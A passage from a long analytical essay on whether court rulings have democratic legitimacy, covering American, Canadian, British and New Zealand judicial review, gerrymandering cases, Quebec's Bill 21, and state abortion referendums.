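The margin of error was 3.2 points, so only the gun ruling had clear majority support, and no clear majority opposed any of the four. Judging by this single poll, the justices overruled elected representatives in these cases without clearly going against public opinion. Dahl's claim therefore holds as a rough tendency, but voters cannot rely on it to correct a particular ruling.

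In Verasight's *Where Americans land on the Supreme Court's power* (2026), 55 percent of respondents agreed that the Supreme Court should say what the Constitution means even when a majority disagrees. But 54 percent wanted stronger ways to control it.

### How hard it is to amend the Constitution

A majority that objects to a constitutional ruling could, in theory, amend the Constitution. Under Article V, two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, as can a convention called at the request of two-thirds of the states, though no such convention has ever been held. Then 38 of the 50 states must ratify the proposal. Thirteen states can therefore block an amendment, and the thirteen least populous contain less than 5 percent of the population.

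The United States has adopted 27 amendments since 1789, and only a handful reversed a Supreme Court decision. One was the Sixteenth Amendment, which allowed a federal income tax in 1913, eighteen years after the Court struck one down. In 1924 Congress proposed an amendment that would let it restrict child labour, but too few states ratified it. The policy prevailed only because the Court reversed itself in 1941.

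Even very broad support may not be enough to overturn a constitutional ruling. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Court held that the Constitution protects burning the American flag as a form of protest. Congress responded with a statute, which the Court struck down the following year. All fifty state legislatures later urged Congress to propose an amendment. The House repeatedly approved one by the required two-thirds, but in 2006 the Senate fell one vote short.

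The flag amendment shows why it is unsafe to infer, as some defenders of judicial review do, that people have tacitly accepted a ruling when they leave it in place. Waldron adds that the ruling determines which side needs the supermajority. Before *Johnson*, opponents of flag burning could win with an ordinary majority. Afterwards they needed two-thirds of Congress and 38 states, although the public had not voted on anything in between.

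State constitutions are often much easier to change than the U.S. Constitution. In May 2008 the California Supreme Court held that the state constitution gave same-sex couples a right to marry, and in November about 52 percent of voters approved an amendment that took the right away. A federal court later held that the amendment violated the U.S. Constitution, and a majority could not easily undo that ruling. How hard a ruling is to undo thus depends on which constitution the judges apply. Easy amendment gives a majority power over minorities as well as over judges.

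### How far the objection reaches

Bickel's difficulty applies fully to a ruling that strikes down a statute under the U.S. Constitution, because only an amendment or a later decision by the Supreme Court can undo it. When the justices uphold a statute, the legislature's choice stands. Waldron also excludes from his objection cases in which courts review executive action, because officials must stay within their legal powers. He cites research suggesting that most of the Court's constitutional cases challenge low-level officials, not legislatures.

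The objection is much weaker against the common law. The judges who created a supermarket's duty to warn about wet floors did not overrule a legislature, and a legislature could replace their rule with an ordinary statute.

It is harder to say whether the objection applies when judges interpret statutes. A judge who misreads a statute can defeat the legislature's choice as surely as one who strikes it down, but the legislature can respond by passing a clearer text, as Congress did after the pregnancy ruling in *Gilbert*. The value of that remedy depends on how often legislatures use it, and the veto points that make Congress poorly reflect the majority's views also make a judge's misreading hard to correct.

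## Judicial review as protection of fair representation

John Hart Ely defended judicial review for the cases that Waldron set aside, in which elections are unfair or the majority disregards a minority's rights. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), Ely argued that judges should leave policy to elected legislatures and focus on keeping representation fair. A court that makes a state hold fair elections overrules a legislature but gives voters more control. If Ely is right, the countermajoritarian difficulty is a weak objection to such a ruling.

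### Footnote four

Ely took his starting point from a case about milk. In 1923 Congress banned interstate shipments of "filled milk", skimmed milk with vegetable fat in place of the butterfat. A manufacturer complained that the ban was meant to protect established milk producers, as the National Constitution Center recounts, but in *United States v. Carolene Products Co* (1938) the Supreme Court upheld it. The justices had recently stopped striking down economic legislation, and Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that courts should normally presume a statute to be valid. In his fourth footnote he suggested that the presumption might be weaker in three situations:

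- The law appears to violate a specific prohibition in the Constitution, such as the ban on laws abridging free speech.
- The law restricts the political processes, such as voting and publishing, that people ordinarily use to get bad laws repealed.
- Prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" stops those processes from protecting them.

*Beyond Carolene Products* (Ackerman, 1985) illustrates the appeal of this approach. Suppose a state keeps Black people from voting, and its all-white legislature then passes segregation laws. A court can strike those laws down without claiming to know better than the voters. It only has to say that a legislature chosen by everyone would not have passed them, which makes the laws less democratic than the ruling.

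### Ely's theory

Ely turned the second and third of Stone's suggestions into a general account of the role of judges. He thought the U.S. Constitution mostly sets up procedures and leaves the choice of policy to politics. Representatives who want to be re-elected usually have reason to consider their constituents' interests, so courts can usually let their decisions stand. Ely identified two ways this can fail. Politicians in office may block the channels of political change, for example by silencing critics or keeping their opponents' supporters from voting. Even when everyone can vote, representatives of the majority may disadvantage a minority out of hostility, or because prejudice keeps them from recognizing interests they share with it.

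Elected officials are badly placed to fix either problem because they often owe their seats to it. Federal judges don't run for office, so Ely considered them better suited. He compared them to antitrust officials, who step in when a company monopolizes a market but don't set prices. He called this "a participation-oriented, representation reinforcing approach to judicial review", as quoted in an encyclopedia at Middle Tennessee State University.

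To identify prejudice, Ely looked for signs that lawmakers had misjudged a group. Losing a vote was not enough, since minorities lose votes in any democracy and some groups, such as burglars, have no fair complaint about being outvoted. People tend to exaggerate the dangers posed by those unlike themselves and to overlook what they have in common with them. Ely was therefore suspicious when white legislators burdened Black citizens, but much less so when they adopted affirmative action at the expense of other white people.

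Under Ely's theory, rulings that protect voting, political speech and racial minorities, including *Loving*, have democratic credentials. The rulings that struck down labour laws do not, because employers had plenty of political influence. Neither does *Roe v. Wade*. Ely said that as a legislator he would have voted for an abortion law similar to the ruling, but he could find no failure of representation for the Court to correct. He conceded that few women sat in legislatures, but pointed out that no fetuses did. According to Doerfler and Moyn (2022), his larger aim was to show that many, if not most, of the Court's beneficial interventions were procedural in this sense.

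### Unequal districts

The reapportionment cases fit the theory best. Tennessee's constitution required the legislature to redraw its districts every ten years, but it had not done so since 1901. People had moved to the cities, and by 1960 about 37 percent of the voters could elect 20 of the 33 state senators. Tennesseans could not put redistricting to a popular vote, and the legislators who could change the map owed their seats to it. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the Supreme Court held that federal courts could hear a challenge to the districts. Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented, arguing that voters should look to politics for relief, although the districts gave most of them too little voting power to obtain it.

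Two years later, in *Reynolds v. Sims*, the Court required both chambers of a state legislature to have districts of roughly equal population. About a quarter of Alabama's people had been able to elect a majority in either chamber. The ruling overrode the legislature, but later Alabama legislatures had a better claim to represent the state's people. Ely thought the rule's great strength was that judges could apply it easily, since they only had to count people.

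*Lucas v. Colorado General Assembly*, decided the same day, is harder to defend this way. In 1962 Colorado's voters had chosen a plan with unequal senate districts over one with equal districts in both chambers. The plan won a majority in every county, and voters could have replaced it by ballot initiative, but the Court struck it down. Politicians had not stopped voters from changing the plan, so a defender of the ruling has to argue that even a majority of voters may not give up equal representation. That argument relies on the value of political equality, which goes beyond keeping the political process open.

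### Gerrymandering after *Rucho*

Equal district populations do not prevent gerrymandering, in which politicians draw districts to favour a party or group. If fifty voters are divided into five districts of ten, a party with twenty supporters can win three districts by placing six supporters in each, which gives 40 percent of the voters 60 percent of the seats. If the winners also draw the next map, they can keep their majority against the voters' wishes, as Ely feared.

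In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), however, five of the nine justices held that federal courts could not decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. North Carolina's Republicans had drawn a map to win ten of thirteen congressional seats, and one of them said openly that he had settled for ten because he didn't think eleven was possible. Maryland's Democrats had drawn one to take a seat from Republicans. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that such maps could be unjust. But he thought the challengers were in effect asking for seats in proportion to votes, which the Constitution does not require, and he found no clear standard for how much partisan advantage was too much.

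Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that courts could use a state's own districting criteria as the standard. An expert had a computer draw 3,000 North Carolina maps using those criteria and no partisan data, and every one would have elected at least one more Democrat than the real map. This is good evidence of manipulation, and it doesn't assume proportional representation. A court would still have to decide how far a map may depart from the typical one. Ely's theory explains why a court should step in, but it doesn't set that limit.

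*Rucho* later made claims of racial discrimination harder to win too. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act covers practices that weaken minority voting power as well as those that keep people from voting. After a federal judge found that Louisiana probably needed a second majority-Black congressional district out of six, the legislature drew one that ran about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge, a shape it chose to protect powerful Republican incumbents. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down the new map, six to three, as unconstitutional racial discrimination and held that Section 2 had never required the second district.

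Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion also changed what challengers have to prove. They must produce an alternative map, drawn without using race as a criterion, that meets the state's political goals as well as the state's own map does. They must also show that party doesn't explain racial differences in voting. Alito feared that litigants would otherwise present partisan complaints as racial ones, because *Rucho* keeps partisan complaints out of federal court.

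Kagan's dissent describes a hypothetical circular district that is 90 percent Black, in a state that is otherwise 90 percent white. Black residents vote heavily for Democrats and white residents for Republicans. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and attaches each to a white district, so Black voters can no longer elect the candidates they prefer. Kagan argued that the Court's new test would leave them without a remedy, because any map that restored their district would take a seat from the Republicans. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* similarly concludes that the Court reduced Section 2 to a ban on purposeful discrimination, although Congress had amended it in 1982 to cover discriminatory results. Alito denied that challengers must prove intent, but he required them to show circumstances that strongly suggest it.

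Six Southern states redrew their maps after *Callais*. According to WashU's *Callais’ impact on voting rights extends beyond 2026 midterms* (2026), Republicans failed to make the gains they wanted in four of them, partly because Black turnout rose sharply. This is the assessment of Travis Crum, a law professor who filed a brief urging the Court to decide the other way. He cautions that one election is limited evidence of the long-term effect.

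Missouri voters challenged a gerrymander by referendum, so judges didn't have to decide what a fair map looks like. The Republican legislature redrew the state's map in 2025 to gain a seventh seat out of eight. Mother Jones' *SCOTUS smacks down Missouri's MAGA map* (2026) reports that opponents collected 300,000 signatures to force a referendum. The Missouri Supreme Court held the referendum valid and barred the map from the November election. When lower federal courts tried to reinstate the map, the U.S. Supreme Court stopped them, with no noted dissents. Schwartz points out in *Supreme Court blocks GOP’s Missouri gerrymander again* that the state had by then already held its primaries under the new map. The judges enforced a power voters already had, so their rulings have strong democratic credentials on Ely's theory. Voters in states without a referendum can't challenge a map this way.

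### Whether process can be separated from values

Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, objected in 1980 that judges can't identify a fair process without deciding which values matter. Legislators may despise both pickpockets and Catholics, and may pass laws against picking pockets and against Catholic worship. Courts protect only the Catholics because they think people have a right to worship but not to steal, and they can't derive that judgment from the legislative process. Tribe added that much of the Constitution, such as the ban on slavery, openly protects substantive values.

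Ackerman raises a related problem with defining prejudice by how legislators reached their view. Under such a definition, legislators are prejudiced if they never seriously considered the other side. If conservatives brought Congress careful arguments for repealing *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which ended legal segregation in schools, most members would probably dismiss them with a slogan. The conservatives would then count as victims of prejudice, but hardly anyone would accept that as grounds for judicial protection.

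*Callais* also supports Tribe. Both sides relied on the statute's guarantee that minority voters should not have "less opportunity" than others to elect representatives of their choice. Alito compared a Black voter's chances with those of any other voter whom the state's lawful criteria place in the same district. Kagan compared what Black residents could achieve as a community with what white residents could. A judge can't choose between these comparisons by appealing to fair process, because each is a view of what makes a process fair.

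Ely partly answered this objection. He admitted that representative democracy is itself a value, but said that the Constitution had already chosen it, through amendments that extended the vote to Black men, women and eighteen-year-olds, among others. People who disagree about abortion can still agree that both sides should vote on it. Dorf, in *Putting the Democracy in Democracy and Distrust*, defends the theory on coherentist grounds, judging it by how well it fits with other settled beliefs rather than requiring neutral premises. McLoughlin (2011), in *The Elysian Foundations of Election Law*, argues that courts have a stronger justification for supervising politics when the empirical evidence is clear.

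Tribe's objection shows that Ely's theory is not neutral, but some of its applications rest on much less contested values than others. Almost everyone can see what was wrong with Tennessee's sixty-year-old map. Limits on campaign spending are far more divisive because they can stop the rich from dominating elections but can also help incumbents by restricting what challengers can spend. Judges who strike down these limits can't show from Ely's theory alone that they have made politics fairer.

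### The groups that courts overlook

Ackerman's best-known criticism is that the footnote protects the wrong minorities. He does not object to courts helping people who cannot vote or organize; his criticism concerns groups that take part freely and still lose. American politics, he says, works largely by bargaining between interest groups, so a court might ask whether prejudice has deprived a minority of its fair share of victories. But that share depends on the group's size, so Black Americans, then about 12 percent of the population, could expect to win fairly often, while Jehovah's Witnesses, at well under 1 percent, could not. A court that only corrected the bargaining would do least for the smallest groups and nothing for an individual on her own.

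He then argues that being "discrete and insular" usually helps a group bargain. A group is discrete if outsiders can easily identify its members, and insular if its members mostly deal with one another. Any large group has trouble getting people to contribute when they can benefit from other people's efforts. An insular group can overcome this more easily because its members feel loyal to it and disapprove of those who don't help. It already has trusted leaders, and churches and businesses through which they can spread a message. If its members live close together, they may also control some seats in Congress.

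A diffuse group has fewer of these advantages, and people who can hide their membership may prefer to. A gay man in 1985 could avoid some hostility by keeping his sexuality secret, but a political movement needed him to be open. Ackerman therefore thought that women, gay people and the poor would increasingly have the stronger claim to judicial protection. *Carolene Products* itself illustrates his point, although he doesn't use it this way. Dairy producers were organized, and the people who might have bought cheaper filled milk were scattered across the country.

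Ackerman's argument works less well for Black voters than he hoped. He points to the 21 Black members of the House in 1984, up from two in the early 1950s, but that was under 5 percent of the chamber. Living close together also helps a community only if the district lines let its members vote together, and Kagan's circular district shows how easily a legislature can take that advantage away.

His argument implies that a ruling protecting a diffuse or hidden group can have as good a claim to democratic credentials as one protecting a racial minority. It also implies that a ruling against prejudice must ultimately rest on principles in the Constitution, so its credentials depend on those of the people who adopted these principles, not on any improvement to political bargaining.

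### Rights as part of democracy

Some philosophers accept that judges must make substantive judgements and deny that this is undemocratic. In *Freedom's Law* (1996), Ronald Dworkin argued that majority rule deserves respect only when the community treats every member as an equal. A majority that bans a minority's religion has broken a condition of democracy, so a court that strikes down the ban does not make the community less democratic. On this view, a ruling that invents a right has no democratic credentials, but *Loving* has full credentials, and Dworkin thought *Roe* did too.

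The weakness of this approach is that a ruling's democratic credentials depend on whether the ruling is correct, which is usually what people disagree about. Waldron accepts that a court may make a society more democratic, but insists that the society still loses something when unelected people decide what democracy requires.

Corey Brettschneider's *Democratic Rights* (2007) takes account of that loss. He holds that democracy includes values such as equality and personal autonomy as well as voting procedures. When a legislature violates these values, some democratic loss is unavoidable, because either the bad law stands or judges override the people's representatives. He thinks a court should step in only when leaving the law in place would be the greater loss. It could therefore strike down a law that jails people for their religion, but not a debatable limit on shop hours. On this view,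 a ruling's democratic credentials are a matter of degree, but judges still decide which loss is greater.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont focuses on the person who brings the case rather than the judges. She argues that judicial review lets any citizen, even one with no hope of winning a vote, demand that other citizens justify a law in terms of everyone's rights. Harel and Kahana also defended a right to a hearing, but Lafont is more interested in the public debate that a lawsuit can start.

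In 1993, for example, Hawaii's supreme court ruled that the state would need a compelling justification for denying marriage to same-sex couples. Voters responded in 1998 with an amendment that let the legislature reserve marriage for opposite-sex couples. After fifteen more years of argument, the legislature extended marriage to same-sex couples. The court had forced the question onto the public agenda without settling it. Lafont's argument best supports the democratic credentials of rulings like this, which prompt the public to give reasons. It is less persuasive for rulings that end the debate. In practice, a citizen also needs money or an advocacy group to bring a major case.

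### Failures beyond the American cases

Ely wrote about the United States, and courts elsewhere have faced failures that he didn't discuss. In *Comparative political process theory*, Gardbaum cites a ruling against a government's suspension of parliament and another that struck down a law because legislators had not deliberated properly. Britain's Supreme Court made the first kind of ruling in 2019, when it held that Boris Johnson's government had unlawfully suspended Parliament for five weeks. Because the judges overrode the executive to let elected representatives meet, even Waldron's argument gives little reason to object.

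Rosalind Dixon, an Australian constitutional scholar, offers the fullest current version of this approach in *Responsive Judicial Review* (2023). She wants courts to counter three dangers: a party or leader gaining a monopoly on power, legislators overlooking how a law affects some people, and legislatures neglecting a problem because they are busy or divided. India's 1860 ban on gay sex illustrates the third danger. In 2013 the Supreme Court upheld the ban and left any change to Parliament. The lower house then refused to consider a bill on it, and in 2018 the Court struck down the ban as it applied to consensual sex between adults.

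Dixon would also vary the strength of a ruling with the danger, so that judges are firm when a government is trying to entrench itself but usually leave legislators room to respond when they have merely overlooked something. The same ruling can therefore have better democratic credentials in one country than in another. For example, a court has a stronger case for striking down a century-old law that no legislature has revisited than for striking down the same law a year after a full debate and vote.

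This argument assumes that judges are independent of the officials they are meant to restrain. In 2016 Bolivia's voters rejected a proposal to let President Evo Morales run for a fourth term. The following year the country's constitutional court allowed him to run anyway, ruling that term limits violated his political rights.

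## Dialogue between courts and legislatures, and popular constitutionalism

Bickel and Waldron objected to courts making constitutional rulings that legislatures cannot reverse. Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand let judges rule on rights but usually leave the last word to elected legislators. The American scholar Mark Tushnet called this arrangement weak-form review. In the United States, the Supreme Court has the last word on the Constitution, but some scholars argue that the public should take that power back, a view known as popular constitutionalism.

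### How weak-form review works

Canadian courts can strike down statutes that violate the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution since 1982. Under section 33, however, Parliament or a provincial legislature can declare that a statute will operate "notwithstanding" certain Charter rights, including freedom of religion, freedom of expression and equality. Legislatures cannot use section 33 to override the right to vote. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it, so voters get an election in between. The New Indian Express' *Canada's top court largely upholds Quebec's secularism law* describes the clause as a compromise with provinces that feared too much federal and judicial influence.

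British judges have less power. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, they must interpret a statute to fit the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights if they can. If they can't, a higher court may issue a declaration of incompatibility, which notifies Parliament of the conflict. The Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025) explains that the statute stays in force and that neither the government nor Parliament has to respond. The declaration does not bind the parties to the case, so a person can win the argument without getting a remedy.

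New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act 1990 bars courts from setting aside a statute because it violates rights. The attorney-general must warn Parliament about bills that appear to violate rights, but Parliament can pass them anyway. In 2018 the country's Supreme Court held that judges could declare a statute inconsistent with rights, although the Act did not mention such declarations. Parliament accepted this, and since 2022 the government has had to respond to each declaration within six months.

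### Counting legislative responses in Canada

Hogg and Bushell (1997), in *The Charter Dialogue between Courts and Legislatures*, argued that judicial review in Canada was less undemocratic than it looked. They described courts and legislatures as in dialogue whenever a legislature could reverse, modify or avoid a ruling by ordinary statute. It could often do this without section 33, because the Charter allows "reasonable limits" on rights. In 1995, for example, the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a broad ban on tobacco advertising. Parliament passed a narrower law two years later, and the Court eventually upheld it. Hogg and Bushell admitted that a ruling could force a subject onto the agenda and influence the new law, but they considered the final decision democratic.

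Hogg and Bushell tested the argument on 65 cases in which courts had struck down a law under the Charter. The sample included all such Supreme Court decisions and several lower court decisions that they considered important. In 44 cases, about two-thirds, the legislature amended the law, and they thought most of the changes were fairly minor. Legislatures took some kind of action after the ruling in 80 percent of the cases. They usually responded quickly. Eleven responses came before the appeals had finished, another 28 within two years, and only four took more than five years.

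In *Six Degrees of Dialogue*, Manfredi and Kelly (1999) found several problems with the count. Hogg and Bushell took most of the lower-court cases from Hogg's textbook, so nobody can tell how typical they are. They also counted six rulings on drug offences as separate examples of dialogue, although Parliament had answered all six with one statute. Courts struck down a law in only 46 percent of successful Charter claims between 1984 and 1997. Judges sometimes add words to a statute instead, as the Supreme Court did in *Vriend v. Alberta* (1998), when it extended a provincial ban on discrimination to cover sexual orientation. The judges' version takes effect without a legislative vote and is left out of a study that counts only struck-down laws.

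Manfredi and Kelly also argued that obeying a court is not dialogue, and called mere repeal close to "Charter ventriloquism". They re-examined 36 Supreme Court decisions that had struck down legislation, and accepted only 12 as genuine dialogue, because in those the legislature had revised the offending section to pursue its aims within the Charter. In seven cases the legislature did nothing, and in five it had changed the law before the Court ruled. In the other 12, the legislature repealed or replaced the law, or the judges amended it.

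Neither count shows what legislators were thinking. A legislature that repeals a law may have come to agree with the judges, while one that amends it may be obeying reluctantly. The Centre for Constitutional Studies (2019) reports a contrasting complaint that legislatures often ignore the judges' advice by redrafting a law with the same objective. Hogg and Bushell's figures are better evidence for the narrower claim that Charter rulings rarely stopped a legislature from pursuing its aims. If that is right, most of these rulings did fairly well on reversibility, whether or not what followed was a "dialogue."

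### Quebec's Bill 21

In *Ford v. Quebec* (1988), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a legislature using section 33 has to follow the correct form but doesn't have to justify its decision. Governments were still reluctant to use the section. Louis-Philippe Lampron, a law professor quoted in CTV News' *Quebec Appeal Court Bill 21 ruling fuels debate on notwithstanding clause*, thinks they feared the political consequences.

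Quebec's legislature invoked section 33 in 2019 when it passed Bill 21, which bans teachers, police officers, judges and some other officials from wearing religious symbols at work. No court had ruled yet, so the legislature was not responding to judges as Hogg and Bushell had described. About 64 percent of Quebecers supported the law, according to *Quebec's War on Religion* in Maclean's. Bouchera Chelbi, a Montreal teacher who wears a hijab, kept her job but could not take a promotion or change jobs within her school board unless she removed it.

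The Supreme Court upheld most of the law on 27 November 2026. Its seven judges wrote four sets of reasons, and the law firm Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026) sets out how they voted:

| Question | Answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Did Quebec validly invoke section 33? | Yes | 7–0 |
| Can courts declare that a law protected by section 33 violates rights? | Yes | 4–3 |
| Should the Court make such a declaration about Bill 21? | No | 4–3 |
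| Can section 28, on equality between the sexes, defeat the ban? | No | 4–3 |
| Can Quebec make members of its legislature uncover their faces? | No | 7–0 |

The second and third answers look inconsistent because one judge was in both majorities. Justice Sheilah Martin agreed that courts could make declarations, but she would have struck down the ban under section 28 and so thought a declaration was unnecessary. The Court therefore issued no declaration, even though a majority found that Bill 21 violated Charter rights. In future cases, Canadian judges can issue something close to a British declaration of incompatibility.

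The Court left open whether a legislature can renew an override forever. Three judges saw no limits on the use of section 33 beyond requirements of form, three thought a legislature could not use it to extinguish a right permanently, and Martin did not decide. L'Express' *Clause dérogatoire* reports that the federal government had argued that repeated use could amend the constitution indirectly.

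Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, welcomed the ruling because it gave accountable legislatures the final word, according to Western Standard's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law*. Quebec renewed the override in 2024 and must decide whether to renew it again in 2029. In CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec’s secularism law* (2026), the head of the school board that brought the case promises to keep campaigning. But Quebecers had just elected a party that wants wider restrictions on religion in public institutions.

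Public pressure has defeated an override before. In 2022 Ontario used section 33 to protect a law banning a strike by school workers, then repealed the law after a public backlash. The workers had large unions behind them, whereas Muslim women who teach in Quebec are a small group. Lampron argues in CityNews' *Quebec’s Bill 21 lands in the Supreme Court* (2026) that elections offer limited protection to minorities because they are minorities. The five-year limit makes legislators more accountable to the majority, but Ely was concerned about people whom the majority disregards.

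### How Britain and New Zealand answer declarations

British courts made 63 declarations of incompatibility between October 2000 and July 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice. Higher courts overturned 13, and four were still open to appeal. Of the remaining 46, five concerned provisions that Parliament had already amended. The government counts 28 of the other 41 as fully addressed: 16 through ordinary legislation, 11 through remedial orders and one through a mix of measures. It had proposed remedial orders for six more and was still considering the other seven.

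These figures suggest that a declaration usually leads to a change in the law, even though nobody is required to change it. In 2004, for example, Britain's highest court declared that detaining foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial violated their rights. The declaration did not free anyone, but Parliament replaced the scheme within three months. The government may respond for reasons other than respect for British judges, because a claimant can go on to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments the UK must implement under a treaty. Ministers also do much of the work of changing the law. They can amend a statute by remedial order, normally with Parliament's approval but without the full process for a bill.

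The count leaves out cases where judges avoid a declaration by stretching the words of a statute. In *Ghaidan v. Godin-Mendoza* (2004), judges interpreted a housing law about people living as a tenant's "wife or husband" to include a same-sex partner. Parliament could have reversed this reading, but it took effect at once, much as the judges' reading did in *Vriend*.

Canada, Britain and New Zealand have all banned convicted prisoners from voting, and courts in each have objected. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down a general ban in 1993 and a narrower one, for sentences of two years or more, in 2002. Parliament could not use section 33 to restore the ban. A Scottish court issued a declaration against the British ban in 2007, but Parliament kept the ban, and the government later made only small concessions to prisoners on temporary release. New Zealand gave the vote back to prisoners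 serving less than three years in 2020, but a new government introduced a bill in 2025 to remove it again.

Elected politicians thus kept control of the question in Britain and New Zealand, as Waldron would want. But the prisoners who lost could not vote against those politicians, so he could not easily tell the prisoners that they had an equal say.

### Popular constitutionalism

Larry Kramer's *The People Themselves* (2004) claims that Americans of the founding era expected the public to have the final say on the Constitution. Judges could refuse to apply a statute that clearly violated it, but they had no special authority to settle its meaning for everyone else. Citizens enforced it through elections, petitions, juries and sometimes riots. In 1798, for example, Congress made it a crime to publish malicious criticism of the government, and federal judges enforced the law. In 1800 voters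 removed the party that had passed it, and the new president, Thomas Jefferson, pardoned those convicted.

Tushnet had gone further in *Taking the Constitution Away from the Courts* (1999), which proposed an amendment to end judicial review. He wanted citizens and legislators to argue directly about principles such as equality and liberty. He thought they would lose little without the courts, because judges' good and bad decisions roughly cancel out.

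Robert Post and Reva Siegel, law professors at Yale, defended a larger role for judges in *Roe Rage* (2007). They accept that courts should enforce constitutional rights, but argue that people who object to a ruling can organize, elect sympathetic politicians and eventually change how judges read the Constitution. They call this democratic constitutionalism. On this view, some backlash is healthy because people remain loyal to a constitution they think they can influence.

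Siegel's main example is the right to own guns. The Second Amendment mentions a "well regulated Militia" and the people's right to bear arms, and for most of the twentieth century federal courts tied the right to militia service. In 1977 activists took over the National Rifle Association and began campaigning for an individual right. They backed sympathetic candidates, and by 2001 the Justice Department had adopted their reading. In a Gallup poll in early 2008, nearly three-quarters of Americans agreed with it. A few months later, in *District of Columbia v. Heller*, five of the nine justices struck down the capital's handgun ban. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion relied on what the amendment's words meant in 1791, but Siegel argues that the modern movement explains why the Court accepted this interpretation when it did.

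The campaign gave *Heller* a connection to public opinion that many rulings lack. However, the elected council of Washington, D.C., had passed the ban, and the city's residents have no senators to vote on confirming justices. The movement won through national elections and appointments in which the people most affected by the ruling had less say than other Americans.

### *Dobbs* and the abortion referendums

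Opponents of *Roe v. Wade* spent almost fifty years campaigning for judges who would overrule it. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), five justices did so, and Justice Alito wrote that the Court was returning the issue of abortion to the people's elected representatives. Polls had found that most Americans wanted to keep *Roe*. Post and Siegel's theory explains how a movement can change constitutional law, but a movement can do so without majority support.

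States then began to hold referendums on abortion, which let voters answer for themselves. Between August 2022 and November 2024 there were 17 contests, treating Nebraska's two rival proposals as one. Supporters of abortion rights won 14. The closest and most contested included these:

| State | Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | August 2022 | Remove the right from the state constitution | 59% against |
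| Kentucky | November 2022 | State that the constitution contains no such right | 52% against |
| Michigan | November 2022 | Add a right | 57% in favour |
| Ohio | November 2023 | Add a right | 57% in favour |
| Missouri | November 2024 | Add a right | 52% in favour |
| Florida | November 2024 | Add a right | 57% in favour, short of the 60% required |
| Nebraska | November 2024 | Ban most abortions after the first trimester | 55% in favour |
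| South Dakota | November 2024 | Add a right | 59% against |

Voters in Kansas, Kentucky, Ohio and Missouri rejected the abortion policy of legislatures they had elected. Voters choose representatives for many reasons at once, so returning a question to elected representatives is not the same as returning it to the people. Three months before Ohio's abortion vote, the state's legislators asked voters to raise the threshold for constitutional amendments to 60 percent, and voters refused. But only about a third of states let citizens propose constitutional amendments by petition, and Texas, which has a near-total abortion ban, is not among them.

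The Kansas vote gave a piece of case law unusually strong democratic credentials. In 2019 the state's supreme court found a right to abortion in the Kansas constitution. Legislators then put an amendment on the ballot to reverse that ruling. The amendment needed only a simple majority to pass, and voters rejected it.

Even after the referendums, state courts still had to decide which older restrictions the new amendments displaced. The results are also not always final. In Missouri, the legislature voted within a year to put a repeal on the ballot.

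### Who speaks for the people

A referendum produces a vote count, but Kramer also has in mind petitions, protests and movements, which can support conflicting positions. Larry Alexander and Lawrence Solum argued in a 2005 review that he left unclear who "the people" are and how they exercise their authority. His theory amounts to legislative supremacy if the people act through Congress. If they act through crowds and campaigns, the most committed citizens have more influence than others, which conflicts with political equality.

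Popular constitutionalism also has trouble protecting people on the losing side. In 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a white high school in Little Rock, despite *Brown v. Board of Education*. Many white Southerners believed that the Court had misread the Constitution and that their states could resist. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), the justices answered that their interpretation bound every state.

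A defender of popular constitutionalism can reply that Faubus did not speak for the people, since Southern states kept many Black citizens from voting. The reply is good, but it relies on Ely's theory, because someone has to judge whether everyone could take part. In the 1950s, Southern legislatures were badly placed to do that.

### Proposals to limit the Supreme Court

Recent reformers want to change the Supreme Court's powers by law instead of relying on public pressure. In *Democratizing the Supreme Court* (2021), Ryan Doerfler and Samuel Moyn distinguish between changing who the justices are and reducing what they can do. Adding seats or limiting terms would mostly shift power from one group of justices to another. Doerfler and Moyn prefer to reduce the Court's power, for instance by requiring a supermajority of justices to strike down an act of Congress, removing some subjects from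 the Court's jurisdiction, or letting Congress override its rulings.

Some of these ideas have precedents. Nebraska's constitution requires five of its seven supreme court judges to agree to strike down a statute, and North Dakota's requires four of five. In 1868 Congress took away the Supreme Court's power to hear an appeal that threatened Congress's programme for governing the defeated South, and the justices accepted this. Today's justices might not, and they would decide whether such a law was valid. An override like section 33 would probably need a constitutional amendment.

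Nikolas Bowie and Daphna Renan, in *The Separation-of-Powers Counterrevolution* (2022), challenge the Supreme Court's role in disputes between Congress and the president. They argue that for much of American history the two elected branches settled these disputes through legislation and politics. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), however, the Court held that Congress could not require the Senate's consent before the president dismissed a postmaster. Bowie and Renan think a statute passed by Congress and signed by a president should normally settle such disputes. By their reasoning, the justices should have deferred to Congress in the 2026 case on removing the heads of independent agencies.

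Critics of these proposals worry that a weaker Court would leave minorities unprotected. Bowie has replied that the Court has often struck down Congress's attempts to protect them. In 1883 it rejected a federal ban on racial discrimination in hotels, theatres and trains, and in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) it disabled a central part of the Voting Rights Act. This reply is persuasive for acts of Congress but not for state laws, which the Court struck down in *Brown* and *Loving*. A reform could treat the two differently. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes drew this distinction in 1913, when he said that the country would survive if the Court could no longer strike down acts of Congress, but that the Union would be in danger if it could not strike down state laws.

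## When a legislature overrides a court or stays silent

Most case law needs none of these reforms, because a legislature can already change it by passing an ordinary statute. Defenders of judge-made law often treat that power as the source of its democratic credentials. Their argument covers both the common law and judges' readings of statutes:

1. Judges make a rule, or decide what a statute means.
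2. An elected legislature can replace the rule or amend the statute.
3. The legislature leaves the decision alone.
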